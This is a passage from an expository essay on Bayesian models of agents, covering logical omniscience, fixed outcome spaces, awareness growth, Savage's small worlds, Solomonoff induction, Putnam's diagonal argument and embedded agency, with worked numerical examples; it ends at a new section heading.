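# Logical omniscience and the fixed outcome space in Bayesian models of agents: why conditioning cannot add new concepts

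## What a probability model fixes in advance, and what conditioning can change

A Bayesian model represents an agent's opinions as probabilities and learning as a rule for revising them in response to evidence. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science use such models, sometimes to describe how people reason but more often to work out how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians share. An agent's credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) should always obey the laws of probability, and the agent should revise them by an operation called conditioning when it receives evidence.

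Neither norm can be applied until someone lists the possibilities among which the probability is divided. This list, the outcome space, stays the same however much the agent learns, and it leads to two old difficulties. The modelled agent is certain of every truth of logic and mathematics, including those nobody has proved, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience. The agent also can never come to consider a possibility that the list left out.

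Two examples illustrate the difficulties separately. In the digit case, someone is asked whether a particular digit of pi is odd, and the digit is so far along the decimal expansion that nobody has computed it. They understand the question but don't know the answer. A probability of one half seems reasonable, since five of the ten digits are odd, yet the definition of pi already determines the answer. In the disease case, a doctor examines a patient whose illness nobody has yet described, so the doctor cannot yet ask whether the patient has that illness.

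### Outcomes, events and conditioning

Suppose the doctor thinks the patient has either flu or a cold. The outcome space, usually written Ω, is then {flu, cold}. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so a doctor who thought the patient might have both illnesses would need a third outcome. An event is a set of outcomes, and the event algebra is the collection of events that have a probability. It contains Ω, and whenever it contains A and B it also contains "not A" and "A or B". Here it has four members: the empty set, {flu}, {cold} and Ω itself.

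Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English version of a German monograph of 1933, laid down the rules that nearly everyone still uses. In their elementary form, a probability function P gives each event in the algebra a number such that:

- P(A) is never negative.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B have no outcome in common, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

If the doctor gives flu a probability of 0.6 and a cold 0.4, then "flu or cold" has probability 1 and "neither" has probability 0. Infinite spaces need a further rule, but nothing below depends on it.

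The doctor needs a finer outcome space that includes fever to learn anything from a thermometer. Suppose nine in ten flu patients and two in ten cold patients run a fever. There are now four outcomes, which form sixteen events. To condition on the patient having a fever, the doctor sets the probability of every outcome without fever to zero, multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1, and adds them to get the probabilities of larger events.

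| Outcome | Before | After learning "fever" |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, fever | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Flu, no fever | 0.06 | 0 |
| Cold, fever | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Cold, no fever | 0.32 | 0 |

Credence in flu has risen from 0.6 to 0.87. The whole update follows from the formula P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E), here 0.54 / 0.62. The two remaining outcomes keep their old ratio of 6.75 to 1, because both include a fever, so learning of the fever gives no reason to shift weight from one to the other.

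### Why the list comes first

Probabilities are shares of a total, so their sizes are undefined until the total is fixed. *The probability of green cheese*, on the website Meaningness, shows what goes wrong without a closed list of outcomes. If the chance of getting across a river in a rowboat is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 has to cover a missing oar (perhaps 0.01), a hole in the boat (about the same), a broken arm (0.001), electric eels, an Ebola outbreak and whatever else comes to mind. Listing enough dangers pushes the total past 1, while stopping early underestimates the chance of failure. A series of ever smaller numbers would keep the sum within bounds, but people don't think of dangers in order of decreasing probability.

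Betting arguments for the probability rules also depend on the list of outcomes. Many Bayesians read a credence as a price: someone with credence 0.75 in A should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this reading to show what is wrong with giving 0.75 to A and 0.30 to "not A". The agent pays $105 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100, and so loses $5 whatever happens. Defenders of the probability rules rely heavily on such Dutch books, sets of bets that look acceptable one by one but together guarantee a loss. But the arithmetic works only if both parties agree which outcomes count as A, and if A and "not A" cover every outcome. Coherence therefore protects a bettor from a guaranteed loss only over the outcomes on the list. The doctor might buy a flu ticket for $60 and a cold ticket for $40, certain that one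 of them will pay $100. If the patient has an undescribed disease, neither pays, and the doctor loses $100 despite having obeyed every rule of probability.

The event must also be chosen before the result is known. Kolmogorov connects his mathematics to experience partly through the principle that an event of very small probability will, for practical purposes, not happen on a single trial. Vovk (2026) notes in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that this principle requires choosing the event beforehand, a condition Kolmogorov left implicit. If you toss a fair coin twenty times, the exact sequence you get has a probability of about one in a million, but it isn't surprising because nobody picked that sequence in advance.

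### Why the agent knows all of mathematics

Philosophers usually treat each outcome as a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, and identify a sentence with the set of outcomes in which it is true. Logical omniscience then takes a few lines to prove.

- A necessary truth holds in every outcome. Its set is therefore Ω, and P(Ω) = 1.
- If A entails B, every outcome in A is also in B. B then consists of A plus whatever part of B lies outside A. These two pieces do not overlap, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).
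- If A and B entail each other, they are the same set, and a function gives one set one number.

Some of this is harmless, since a doctor who gives flu a probability of 0.6 should give "flu or cold" at least 0.6. But the proofs apply however hard an entailment is to see. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so "the digit is odd" is true in every outcome or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0. The reasonable answer is one half, but the model has no event that represents the statement and has that probability.

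Leonard Savage, whose work is a foundation of Bayesian decision theory, remarks in a footnote to *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that a logical person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions. These are propositions that can be proved or disproved. He adds later that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. His list of things a person might be uncertain about includes pi, but he concedes that the example is "a little anomalous", since enough hard thinking would remove the uncertainty.

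Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, allows that some apparent uncertainty about necessary truths is really uncertainty about something else, so those cases can be reconciled with the model. A man walking about in a T-shirt is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same fact, and his ignorance concerns the Fahrenheit scale. Other cases cannot be explained this way. A weak chess player who knows the position and all the rules makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Explaining the mistake move by move would tell the player nothing new. Schwarz treats this as a failure of access, in which the player has the information but has not put it together. The digit case is similar, since a person can know exactly what pi is and how to compute it without knowing the digit.

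### Boolean and deductive omniscience

Just how much mathematics the agent has to know depends on what goes into the outcomes, a point that loose statements of the problem tend to hide. Nothing in Kolmogorov's rules forbids an outcome space with two members, "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even", at 0.5 each. The agent in that model is certain that the digit is either odd or not odd, and has no further opinion about arithmetic at all. Call this Boolean omniscience: certainty of whatever is true purely by virtue of "and", "or" and "not". The bare rules require this much and no more. (It is already beyond human powers in general. A truth table for a hundred simple sentences has about 10³⁰ rows.)

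Deductive omniscience, certainty of everything that follows by any valid proof, requires a further assumption. One option is to treat outcomes as possible worlds, since mathematics is the same in all of them. Another is to use a richer logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a second version of the rules, in which probabilities attach to the sentences of a formal language and every logical truth gets 1. If "logical truth" covers only "and", "or" and "not", the agent is Boolean-omniscient. Suppose instead that it covers reasoning with "all" and "some", and let T be the conjunction of the arithmetic axioms used to calculate the digit. The calculation amounts to a proof from T, so if the digit is odd, T entails "the digit is odd". By the entailment rule, an agent with credence 1 in T must then also have credence 1 that the digit is odd.

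The two-outcome model can coherently assign 0.5 because it leaves out everything that bears on the digit. If the algebra also included the axioms and the steps of the calculation, with the full logic that connects them, assigning 0.5 would be incoherent. An adequate account of mathematical uncertainty would let the agent see some of those connections and be unsure about the rest.

### What conditioning leaves alone

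Could learning repair a poor outcome space? Write P_E for the function that results from conditioning on E, where P(E) is above 0:

P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Kolmogorov verified that P_E obeys the same rules as P. It is never negative, it gives Ω the value P(E) / P(E) = 1, and it adds up over events that do not overlap, because P does. The formula defines P_E(A) only for events A that already have a probability under P. P_E therefore covers exactly the same event algebra as P, so conditioning cannot add events to represent new concepts.

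Conditioning also leaves probabilities of 0 unchanged. If P(A) = 0, then "A and E" also has probability 0 because it is part of A, and 0 divided by P(E) is 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis in logic from Amsterdam, points out that the argument assumes only that P(E) is above 0. No evidence, however strong, can therefore raise P(A). Probabilities of 1 stay fixed for the same reason. If P(A) = 1, then "not A" has probability 0 before and after conditioning, so P(A) remains 1.

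Here, a new concept is a distinction or possibility that the agent's event algebra could not previously express. Conditioning leaves the algebra unchanged, so it cannot add a new concept, however many times it is repeated. It can shrink the set of events the agent is uncertain about but never enlarge it, because an event that reaches probability 0 or 1, such as "no fever" in the doctor's case, stays there.

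Evidence is often uncertain, and Richard Jeffrey generalized conditioning to handle such cases. Suppose an unreliable thermometer raises the doctor's credence in "fever" from 0.62 to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule averages the conditional probabilities of flu, 0.87 given fever and 0.16 given no fever, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the new probability of flu is 0.80. Because "fever" has not become certain, later evidence can lower its probability again, which ordinary conditioning would not allow. But Jeffrey's rule still assigns probabilities only to events in the original algebra. It also leaves any event with probability 0 at 0, because the event's conditional probability is 0 both given "fever" and given "no fever".

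### Expansion and refinement

Conditioning cannot add possibilities to a model. That kind of change is called awareness growth, and it takes two forms. Expansion adds a possibility that lies outside all the old ones, while refinement splits an old possibility into finer ones. In Romanovskiy's example, a woman is guessing where her partner will take her for an anniversary dinner, with credence 1/3 each in an Indonesian, an Italian and a Surinamese restaurant. If a flatmate mentions that Indonesian cooking may be Balinese or Javanese, her Indonesian option splits in two, which is refinement. If the flatmate instead reports overhearing talk of a Mexican restaurant, she gains a fourth option outside the other three, which is expansion.

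The disease case, with the doctor's original list, is an expansion. The old space was {flu, cold}, and "flu or cold" had probability 1. The new space is {flu, cold, new disease}, and its three probabilities must sum to 1. If "flu or cold" stays at 1, the new disease gets 0, and by the proof above, conditioning on later evidence will leave it there. To give the new disease 0.1, the doctor has to lower "flu or cold" to 0.9. For example, flu could get 0.54 and cold 0.36, which keeps their old ratio of three to two, though nothing so far requires the doctor to keep it. Whatever the split, the probability of "flu or cold" has dropped from 1 to 0.9. Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so it could not have produced this reasonable change.

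Refinement fails in a different way. Suppose the doctor learns that flu comes in types A and B. The old algebra contained {flu}, with probability 0.6, but no smaller nonempty subset of it. It therefore assigned no probability to "influenza B", which is different from assigning it probability 0. A doctor who gives influenza B probability 0 would give away a ticket that pays $100 if the virus turns out to be type B, whereas a doctor who has never drawn the distinction has no price for the ticket and would first have to ask what it meant. Once the doctor draws the distinction, the probabilities of the two types must add up to 0.6, provided that the doctor has no reason to change the probability of flu as a whole. They could be 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.59 and 0.01, and nothing in the old model favours either split.

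Real episodes often mix the two. In an example from Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, finding pears in the fridge raises one's credence that a roommate went shopping from about 0.5 to about 0.8, by ordinary conditioning. Then one notices that the pears still have their leaves and carry no stickers. Perhaps they came from a farm, and perhaps a friend named Nina, who grows pears, has visited. This divides "pears" into farm pears and shop pears (a refinement) and adds Nina to a list of possibilities that had included only the roommate and nobody (an expansion). Conditioning cannot add Nina, because it can only remove possibilities and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

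The form a case takes depends on how the original outcomes were described. If the doctor's two outcomes had been "viral" and "not viral", the undescribed disease would have fallen under one of them, and discovering it would have been a refinement.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage built this limit into his theory and expressed concern about it in print. He called the object of a person's uncertainty the world, and a complete description of it a state. For example, if only the one brown egg in a dozen matters, the world has two states, rotten and good. In the larger world of all twelve eggs, the brown egg is rotten in 2¹¹, or 2,048, different states. A small world in this sense is formed by ignoring distinctions between the states of a larger one, without leaving any states out.

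Under that last condition, every state of a larger world was already inside some state of the smaller one, so moving from one of Savage's small worlds to a larger one can refine a person's awareness but never expand it. The doctor who wrote down "flu" and "cold" left some states out altogether. Savage mentions omitting states only in passing, as a convenience when the person regards them as virtually impossible. That doesn't cover a disease nobody has thought of, because nobody has judged how likely it is.

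In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook also does not know whether one bad egg would ruin the omelet, Savage says to use four states instead of two, and that nothing could be simpler. This is true for the modeler, but the agent inside the model cannot add states, because the modeler chooses them before assigning any probabilities and the agent conditions only afterwards.

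Savage also knew that people could not specify every possibility in advance. Under his ideal, which he called "Look before you leap", a person would compare every policy for the rest of their life against every state of the world and decide once. He called this "utterly ridiculous" when carried to the limit, and thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. In practice, they pick out a small world and apply the theory there. He could give no rule for choosing the small world, and believed that the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

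Savage found one way that a small world can satisfy all seven of his postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. He derived probabilities from preferences among bets, and the value of the prize in a small-world bet, such as a convertible, depends on facts that the small world omits. Suppose a small world has two equally probable halves, and the car is worth twice as much to its owner in the first half as in the second. The owner's preferences among bets on the two halves will then match those of somebody who gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Savage thought the danger remote, but admitted that he had no workable test for it that did not rely on the all-inclusive grand world.

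Later writers cite Savage on the limits of Bayesianism. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he insisted that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in a small world. That seems a little strong, since his theory is about the grand world, and small worlds are where he hoped people could use it. The meaning of "large" has also changed. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), a small world is one whose structure the agent fully knows, and a large world is one where the agent cannot anticipate everything that might turn out to be relevant. Savage's grand world is enormous, but it is not large in this sense, because all its states are there from the start. In Aronowitz's account, each small world is neat and complete, and new theories cause trouble when an episode crosses from one small world into another, a step that Savage's method does not cover.

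### One assumption, two separate repairs

Logical omniscience and the closed list both come from assuming that the agent knows what all the outcomes are and which sentences are true in each. A necessary truth is obvious to such an agent because it is true in every outcome. The agent can learn only which outcome is the actual one.

A repair for one difficulty may not repair the other. In the two-outcome model of the digit, the agent is properly unsure about arithmetic, but the list of outcomes is still closed, so the model would not help a doctor think of a new disease. Conversely, a doctor who adds an outcome whenever a colleague describes a new illness, and adjusts the old credences sensibly, may still be a perfect logician about whatever is on the list, and so know every digit of pi. Romanovskiy accepts this combination. He grants his agents logical omniscience but not credences in all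 possible propositions, which he regards as a kind of foreknowledge because today's scientists would need to know the content of theories that nobody has yet invented. The remedies also require different resources, since more computing time would settle the digit but would not tell the doctor about an illness on which there is nothing yet to compute.

In the disease case, the most direct remedy is to start with a list long enough to include every possible disease. Savage was drawn to a similar idea, which was to adopt a single world so large, such as the whole history of the universe, that one would never have to choose another. He held back because the description is vague, and he suspected that making it precise would mean it no longer covered everything.

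## An outcome space large enough for everything

### All possible worlds

A doctor whose list of diseases is too short might replace it with the set of all possible worlds, each specified in full detail. Any disease that anyone will ever describe already occurs in some of these worlds, so the event "the patient has this disease" exists, and has a probability, before anybody has named the disease. The outcome space would never need to be expanded or refined, and every discovery would be ordinary evidence that rules out some worlds.

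Nobody can write this list down. Three hundred independent yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and specifying a complete world takes answers to far more than three hundred questions. A philosopher can refer to the whole set without listing it, by writing "let Ω be the set of all possible worlds". But that doesn't help the doctor price a bet on the undescribed disease. To give the disease a probability, the doctor has to pick out the worlds that contain it, which takes the concept that the doctor lacks.

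In the digit case, the larger space makes matters worse. The two-outcome model at least allowed a credence of one half, which is impossible here because only one of the two values occurs in any possible world. Anyone who tried to draw up the list would also get stuck, because they would have to know whether the digit is odd before they could decide whether to include a world in which it is. (Treating the digit as one trial in a long series of unknown digits brings back the one half, but the outcomes are then no longer worlds.)

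### Solomonoff's mixture

Savage suspected that an exact description of the all-inclusive world would no longer cover everything. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published a proposal that is exact and still covers an enormous amount. Algorithmic information theory measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff held that any induction problem can be recast as predicting how a long string of symbols will continue. For instance, the doctor's case notes could become a string of 0s and 1s that grows with each patient.

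The outcomes are all the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The agent sees one of them a bit at a time and gives a probability to each next bit. For any finite string x, the sequences that begin with x form an event, and μ(x) is its probability. A probability measure on this space is a function μ with two properties:

- μ(empty string) = 1.
- μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every finite string x.

Each hypothesis is a measure of this kind. "Fair coin" gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to every string of n bits, while "all 1s" gives probability 1 to any string of 1s and 0 to everything else. A measure is computable if some program can calculate μ(x) for any x, as precisely as anyone likes. Programs are finite texts, so it is possible in principle to number them, and there is therefore a sequence μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on that includes every computable measure. Solomonoff's prior is a weighted mixture of them all:

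ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Every weight is positive, and the weights sum to at most 1. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x), which is ordinary conditioning.

A mixture of two hypotheses shows how this kind of learning works. Suppose "all 1s" has weight 1/1,024 and "fair coin" has the rest. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of "all 1s". After ten 1s in a row, the two hypotheses are about equally probable, and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is about 3/4. After twenty, "all 1s" has a probability of about 0.999.

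The weights in the full mixture favour simple hypotheses. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a hypothesis μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. This length depends on the programming language, which is formally a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 100 bits long gets weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin 100 times.

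The weights have to be positive because conditioning never raises a probability of 0. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore requires a prior above 0 for any hypothesis that might be true, however unlikely. Some sensible-looking priors don't meet this requirement. Hutter's example is a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely at the start. After n ravens, b of them black, the rule gives a probability of (b + 1) / (n + 2) that the next is black. But "all ravens are black" has a prior of 0, since it is a single point among infinitely many proportions. After a thousand ravens, all black, the probability that the next million will all be black is only about 0.001. If "all ravens are black" instead starts with a weight of one half, its probability after the same thousand ravens is about 0.999. Hutter also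 gives positive weight to every proportion that a program can compute, and then to every computable measure.

### A bound on the extra loss

The main result about such mixtures is stated in terms of log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that appeared. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add. The total loss of the mixture on a string x is therefore −log₂ ξ(x), and the total loss of hypothesis i is −log₂ μᵢ(x).

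The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ

The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log₂ wᵢ. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the extra loss is at most 100 bits in total, which averages to at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. Hutter also gives a version for hypotheses that predict every bit with certainty. If such a hypothesis is true and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits sum to at most about 69 over the infinite sequence, so they must shrink towards 0.

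The proof holds wherever the sequence comes from. Another predictor can still do better than the mixture on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a program that prints only zeros, which loses nothing on the all-zero sequence, while the mixture always loses something. The proof also doesn't depend on the preference for simplicity, because any positive weights give a bound of the same form. For this reason, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the theory does much to justify Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses.

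### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam had already published an argument in 1963 that limits any proposal of this kind. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a formula for how strongly given evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required that such a formula eventually learn to predict any pattern that a program could generate, since human scientists would, and that it be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no formula can meet both requirements.

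Take any computable predictor, and build a sequence against it as follows:

1. Run the predictor before any bits have appeared. If it gives 1 a probability below one half, make the first bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
2. Run the predictor on the bits chosen so far, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The predictor gives each bit in the sequence a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the rest of the construction is trivial. A program written for this sequence would therefore have zero loss, which means that no fixed bound on the predictor's extra loss can hold.

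Laplace's rule shows how simple the missed pattern can be. With 1 for a black raven and 0 for any other, the recipe gives:

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever. A child would notice this within a dozen bits, but Laplace's rule ignores order and keeps giving probabilities close to one half. One can write a program that looks for alternation, but the recipe will then produce another computable sequence that the new program fails to predict.

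The probability that the predictor gives to the first n bits of its own bad sequence is a product of n numbers, each at most one half. The product is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the whole infinite sequence has probability 0. Every computable prior therefore gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture gives every computable sequence a positive probability, because each one has its own hypothesis with positive weight. The mixture is therefore not computable, as Solomonoff knew in 1964.

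### Waiting for someone to propose a theory

Putnam thought the problem was using a fixed rule that goes straight from data to predictions. He described a different method, in which people propose hypotheses over time and the scientist predicts with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. Suppose somebody proposes the true hypothesis. Only finitely many others came before it, and the data will eventually refute each one that makes a false prediction. After that, the scientist always predicts correctly. This method would beat Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence once anyone suggested that the bits alternate.

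Putnam concluded that science needs theories, and that a method open to new ones can succeed where every fixed rule fails. In the disease case, the doctor's colleagues propose the new theories, so the doctor does not have to calculate them from old notes.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that the comparison is unfair. The stream of proposals acts as an oracle, a source of answers from outside the method, and a stream that contained every computable hypothesis could not itself be computable. If the scientist's method includes a program that generates the proposals, it is a fixed rule again and the diagonal argument defeats it. If outside help is allowed, a Bayesian can also use it, by starting with whatever class of hypotheses the oracle supplies, so Putnam's argument fails as a case against Bayesians in particular.

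But the reply gives the Bayesian the hypotheses at the start, whereas Putnam's scientist can receive them at any time. A Bayesian who hears of a new hypothesis halfway through must take probability from the others to give to it. The doctor faced the same problem when lowering the probability of "flu or cold" from 1 to 0.9, which conditioning cannot do. Putnam's method avoids this problem only because it uses no probabilities.

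### Levin's repair

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable partly because it relies on a list of the computable measures. These can be numbered in principle, but no program can print the list, because no program can determine in general which other programs will keep giving answers and which will run forever without finishing. In work published from 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, got around this by including the programs that get stuck.

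A machine that reads random bits and prints a sequence as it goes might print 0110 and then run forever without printing anything more. If this has positive probability, then μ(0110), the probability that the output starts with 0110, is larger than μ(01100) + μ(01101). A function that allows this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure. The functions that such machines produce are also semi-computable, which means that a program can approximate each value μ(x) from below. The program runs the machine on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, and adds to a running total whenever it finds another input that prints x. The total never falls and it converges to μ(x), but nobody can tell how far it still is from that value.

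A program can list all these machines because it no longer has to exclude the ones that get stuck. The mixture of all their semimeasures is also a semi-computable semimeasure, so the class contains a member that satisfies the loss bound against every other member. Putnam's two conditions seem to both hold at once, in a slightly weaker form.

Sterkenburg objects that a predictor uses the ratio ξ(x1) / ξ(x), not ξ(x) itself. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down, and semi-computability is lost. He proves this by a variant of Putnam's construction. If a program could approach the predictions from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We write 1s until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The estimate must eventually exceed one half, because "all 1s" is a computable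 sequence and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which the predictor gave a probability below one half. The predictor therefore fails on a computable sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it learns them all.

The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, with no guarantee that each one improves on the last. If every limit-computable method counts as a possible predictor, Putnam's argument applies again, now with an oracle that decides which programs halt, and there is no best limit-computable predictor. Sterkenburg finds the same at each further level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions. He also asks how anyone could use such a predictor, since someone who has to predict today must stop the calculation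 at some point. If they follow a computable rule for when to stop, they have a computable predictor, which some computable sequence defeats. Without such a rule, it is hard to see how they could carry out the method.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, agrees that the obstruction remains for every deterministic oracle, but finds an exception by building on an earlier idea for an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The oracle takes questions of the form "is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program might ask the oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances, the program prints 1 with probability exactly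 one half, and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, the class of hypotheses contains its own best predictor, and the predictions are computable given the oracle. This makes the ideal consistent but still unattainable, because no ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, the predictor would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply to it.

### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff's approach usually treat the uncomputable mixture as a standard to approximate, for example by considering only short programs and stopping each after a fixed time. Another worry is that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. The program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones on a natural machine, but longer on an odd enough one, where someone who has seen ten zeros will expect a one. Supporters usually answer that all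 Solomonoff priors almost surely agree in the long run, because each gives positive probability to everything that the others do.

Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers conflict. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation must give probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. For example, Laplace's rule gives the alternating sequence probability 0, while another computable predictor might give it a weight of one in a thousand. If the bits do alternate, the second predictor will soon be nearly certain of each next bit while the first stays near one half, and more data will never make their predictions converge. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would build in an assumption about the world that Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. So a defender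 of the theory cannot have both long-run agreement and a usable method.

The advice to approximate is also very weak. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of universal machine and limits on computing time. He says the advice then amounts to little more than a suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible.

### Whether anything new is ever needed

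Hutter defends the universal class on the grounds that nobody ever has to add to it. He calls the computable measures the largest class that matters from a computational point of view, and notes that finding an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, here the view that computers can in principle simulate any physical process. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the question of how a Bayesian should add a hypothesis thought of late, and what prior to give it. The question does not arise with a universal class, because the class includes every computable hypothesis from the start.

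The defence is strong in the disease case. If an undescribed disease affects patients in a regular way, some program gives good probabilities for their records. Suppose the shortest such program is 5,000 bits long. The mixture has given it a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ from the start. By the loss bound, the mixture will predict the records almost as well as that program does, with at most 5,000 bits of extra loss in total, even if nobody has thought of the disease.

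However, the defence covers only hypotheses that give a probability to every bit, and much of what people discover is less complete. Kusum describes a sequence, due to Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The bits in between follow no computable rule and depend on the predictor's own forecasts. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor (the semi-computable version, with its leaks) can fail to learn this repetition. Rescaling the probabilities to remove the leaks fixes this, and Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle also learns it. The failure shows that the loss bound alone does not guarantee that a predictor will learn every computable regularity.

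Even when the agent predicts well, it never acquires a new concept in the sense used here. The space of sequences never changes, and the only events in it concern bits. Whoever set up the coding decided what the bits would record before the first patient arrived. If the code has places for temperature and cough but none for a blood test that nobody has invented, it cannot record the test's results. An open-ended record, such as raw text or a video feed, avoids this problem, but "the patient has this disease" is still not an event about bits. One could enlarge the algebra with events about which hypothesis is true, so that the disease corresponds to a set of programs, but somebody would then have to specify which programs belong in the set. The doctor had the same trouble with the set of possible worlds. Solomonoff's proposal replaces a closed list of diseases with a closed list of programs.

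Now suppose the bits record whether successive digits of pi are odd. Before seeing any of them, the mixture gives the millionth bit a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This reflects uncertainty about which program generates the bits, whereas the two-outcome model allowed uncertainty about the digit itself. Given the hypothesis that the bits come from pi, the probability is 0 or 1, because the calculation treats every consequence of every hypothesis as already known. So the model also cannot represent someone who knows that the bits come from pi but has not computed the millionth digit.

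### An agent inside the world

Bayesian theorems often assume realizability, which means that the true process behind the data is among the hypotheses and has a positive prior. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain which guarantees remain without this assumption. The loss bound still holds, because its proof does not depend on what the true process is. They therefore deny that an agent with Solomonoff's prior has to assume that the world is computable. Whatever the world is like, the agent will predict nearly as well as any computable predictor. Other guarantees can fail: the agent's probabilities may not match observed frequencies, its estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and its opinions may swing back and forth forever.

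For example, an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a fair coin: that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. Because the coin is fair, that lead wanders without limit in both directions, and the agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other for as long as the tosses go on. Its total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But either hypothesis loses about 0.085 bits more per toss, on average, than a predictor that knew the coin was fair, and conditioning never closes that gap.

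Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent is too small to use Solomonoff's class, even though a class that large seems unlikely to leave out the truth. Their example is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which chooses actions using Solomonoff's prior. AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is uncomputable and stands outside the environments it reasons about. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than the whole, so it has no room for a fully detailed model of the world, which would have to include the agent and the model in its head.

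Self-reference adds a difficulty that more memory would not remove. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will see the map and then build a different route. No map that names a single route can be accurate. The builders correspond to Putnam's sequence. The reflective oracle deals with both by answering at random, but the agents who use it still need unlimited computing power.

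A small agent might still hold a true hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant allow that it might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, which could take up very little space, and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. But such an agent could not update in the Bayesian way. Conditioning requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and an agent that cannot work out what its hypothesis implies about the next observation does not know how much that observation should change the hypothesis's probability.

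## Probability over propositions, without outcomes

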